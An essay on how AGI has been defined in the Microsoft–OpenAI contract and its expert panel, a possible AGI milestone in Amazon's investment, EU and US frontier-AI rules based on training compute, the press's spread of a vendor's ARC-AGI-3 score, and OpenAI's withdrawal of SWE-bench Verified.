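An independent evaluator can publish a fair score and have no effect on the company it tested. The company is more likely to pay attention when someone else can use the result to take away its money, rights or customers. For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft came close to attaching such consequences to AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built it.

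### Microsoft's license and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in return for access to its technology. In its July announcement, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". According to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licenses would not cover AGI.

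The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter, and neither document explains "most". Microsoft had therefore let OpenAI end part of the deal by applying a vague definition to OpenAI's own product. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession in 2019, when the question seemed abstract.

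OpenAI and Microsoft later added a profit requirement to their definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as additional to outperforming people at most work.

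The Decoder expected OpenAI to need many years to reach this threshold, because the company forecast no annual profit before 2029. But the reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have tried to satisfy it with a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. Apple earns roughly $100 billion a year without AGI, and a company with a very capable model could lose money if its competitors sold equally good ones for less.

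It is unclear how the profit condition fitted with the board's power to decide. Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could determine when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would declare it prematurely, based on one high-performing model. A firm $100 billion profit condition should have removed most of that worry. Either the condition was looser than The Information's report suggests, or Microsoft doubted it could enforce the condition.

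### The expert panel

In October 2025, the companies agreed that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published show which of Microsoft's rights depended on AGI, and OpenAI (2026) announced their replacements the following April:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
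| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive license, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's shareholding | About 27%, with or without AGI | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

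Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API is the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

The panel had less power than its role suggests. A "yes" would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but Microsoft would have kept its shares and its access to OpenAI's products. Reuters puts the payments at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. On annual revenue of $30 billion, for example, OpenAI would have saved $6 billion a year.

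OpenAI therefore stood to gain financially from a "yes" and Microsoft from a "no". Each would have looked hard for weaknesses in the other's evidence, which is better than letting one of them decide alone. This is why Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft.

Outsiders had no way to judge the panel, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, criteria or a clear definition of AGI. Under the published terms, the panel would verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it, so nobody else could ask for a ruling. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but they described neither (OpenAI, 2026). There is no sign that the companies ever published a list of panelists or any criteria.

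The April announcement does not mention AGI. It describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison and The Verge concluded from this that the clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause, and with it the only known commercial test for AGI, while settling a disagreement about cloud computing, not because they had found a better test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, a plan Microsoft thought might violate their contract.

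Just over four months later, OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Under the October terms, lawyers might have asked whether this counted as declaring AGI, and billions of dollars could have depended on the answer, but by September such a declaration no longer affected the contract.

### A possible AGI clause with Amazon

OpenAI may have another contract that depends on AGI. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached AGI. According to GeekWire, the companies' filings split the investment into $15 billion at the start and up to $35 billion later. Amazon must pay the later amount if OpenAI goes public or if a milestone that is blacked out in the published filing occurs. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

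If the Amazon milestone is AGI, OpenAI could gain $35 billion in investment by reaching it, and the public doesn't know what counts as AGI or who decides. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire takes as a sign that the milestone isn't AGI. But his remark is about deals that stop at AGI, and the Amazon milestone would start a payment, so it could still be AGI.

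Reuters points out that other industries have learned to avoid vague conditions when a lot of money is at stake. Investors in catastrophe bonds take on part of the cost of a disaster in exchange for regular payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over what the bonds covered. Newer bonds more often depend on something easy to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy makers of experimental drugs often promise a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

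A contract could require a specific benchmark score, such as 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. This condition would be much easier to check than one based on "most economically valuable work", but a model can score 90% on a puzzle test without being able to do most jobs. Drug approval partly avoids this problem because a public agency weighs all the evidence, but no agency does that for AGI.

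### What the law measures

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States makes a company's duties depend on whether its model is AGI. The US defense authorization act for 2026 does mention AGI, but as a subject for a Pentagon committee to study.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This category includes the models behind ordinary chatbots, though its definition sounds a little like AGI. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act compares models with one another rather than with people, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

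A model is presumed to qualify if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. For most language models, engineers can estimate this number as

6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

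The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computing used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks and how autonomously it works
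- its reach in the EU market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 businesses there use it
- the number of registered users

The amount of computing used to train a model is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't change with the harness used to run the model. But it is a poor measure of what the model can do. A more efficient developer can build an equally capable model with less computing, and a model can also perform better after training by reasoning for longer.

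Independent measures could enter the law through the benchmarks in the annex, which the Commission can add to as technology changes. A company wants the highest possible score at a product launch, but it might prefer a low one if a high score brought extra duties. OpenAI advertised 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but a regulator who accepted any official result could have received the 17.5% that Astra scored on low effort with the Standard harness. The law would have to specify the harness and settings, or let the regulator choose them.

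The Act also has a panel of scientific experts. Unlike the panel in the Microsoft agreement, it can alert the Commission to a model without waiting for the developer to declare anything. Its members must be independent of AI developers and publicly disclose their interests. The Commission makes the final decision, so the panel's opinion isn't binding by itself, but companies can't remove the panel through negotiation.

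American states have also used computing thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also disclose how far they use outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

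Audit laws usually require checks of something narrower than general ability. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An auditor can do this without deciding whether the software is intelligent. An auditor could similarly check whether the developer of a frontier model had followed its own safety plan.

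Lawmakers have a good reason to leave AGI out of legislation. A model that is excellent at hacking can do great harm even if it can't learn a video game, and a law that applied only to AGI would not cover it. So even a perfect open measure of AGI would have no direct legal effect today. Its individual parts, especially tests of autonomy and learning, might be more useful to regulators than its total score.

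### How Astra's score spread

No contract or law depended on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, so it mattered mainly because it influenced what people believed. The comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The Next Web later acknowledged that its launch coverage had made this comparison without explaining that the scores came from different setups, and that a follow-up article had described human parity on the same basis.

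The change of harness accounted for about 40% of the apparent gain. The Next Web's correction was unusually frank, but its headline overcorrected by attributing the score to "a harness, not the model". Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar memory features in OpenAI's own test, so those features probably could not have produced 99.9% without a much better model.

Other numbers changed as people repeated them. Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, although the foundation's table lists 62.7%. Live Science reported both harness results and the foundation's refusal to call Astra AGI, but said Astra's price had risen 250%, from $4 to $10 per million input tokens. The increase is 150%, since the new price is two and a half times the old one.

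Live Science also wrote that results from Artificial Analysis "contradict" OpenAI's. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, and did worse than Sol on its version of GDPval. But the index and ARC-AGI-3 contain different tasks, so a model can improve greatly on one and not at all on the other. Depending on which result they saw, a reader who saw only one could reasonably conclude that Astra was a huge advance or no advance.

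The ARC Prize Foundation had a lot of control over the official scores but little over which one people repeated. It published results for both conditions and every effort level, along with a warning about AGI, at the same time as the vendor's announcement, which is what critics usually ask of an evaluator. This still helped, because The Next Web could find its mistake in the foundation's table without needing anything from OpenAI. But corrections take time, and some people who read the original article will never see the correction.

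An evaluator could ask for more in return for testing a model before launch, such as requiring the vendor to quote the Standard score wherever it quotes the adapter score. MLCommons already has rules about how companies may advertise their MLPerf results. OpenAI might have refused such a condition, but it wanted an official score on launch day, so the foundation had some bargaining power.

### When a vendor drops a benchmark

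Vendors can also endorse a benchmark and later withdraw the endorsement. SWE-bench, which began as an academic project, asks a model to fix real problems reported in open-source software, then tests the fixes automatically. In 2024, to improve the benchmark, OpenAI and its creators had 93 programmers check 1,699 of the problems. They kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became one of the most widely quoted measures of programming ability.

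In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of progress and that it would stop reporting scores on it. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix that the problem report didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the report didn't mention. OpenAI also found signs of contamination, since leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problems from memory.

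These figures are a strong reason to drop the benchmark. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty even after the programmers had checked them. By the companies' own figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had recently scored 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 80.0%. That gap is only four or five problems, far fewer than the number known to be faulty, so nobody should have used it to decide which model was better at programming.

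The benchmark's faults were real whatever OpenAI's motives for withdrawing its support. Someone might suspect those motives because the same scores put a competitor slightly ahead, but contamination could have inflated OpenAI's own scores too. A better objection is that the audit covered only problems that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests lenient enough to accept bad fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems from Scale AI, as a replacement. In July it withdrew that recommendation too. This was better than continuing to recommend a test it had lost confidence in. The reversal also drew attention to OpenAI's own poor choice five months earlier, which makes the withdrawal harder to explain as simple self-interest.

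One vendor helped establish a standard test, announced its end, named a successor and then rejected the successor, all within two years. Evaluators have no comparable power over vendors. The ARC Prize Foundation can announce that a score doesn't prove AGI, but it can't stop OpenAI from advertising the score.

A benchmark's owner could rely less on such endorsements by auditing the questions itself on a published schedule. It could then remove faulty problems and rescore old models on the rest. Epoch AI similarly corrected FrontierMath and kept it in use. Vendors could still stop reporting their results, but anyone with access to the models could keep running the test.
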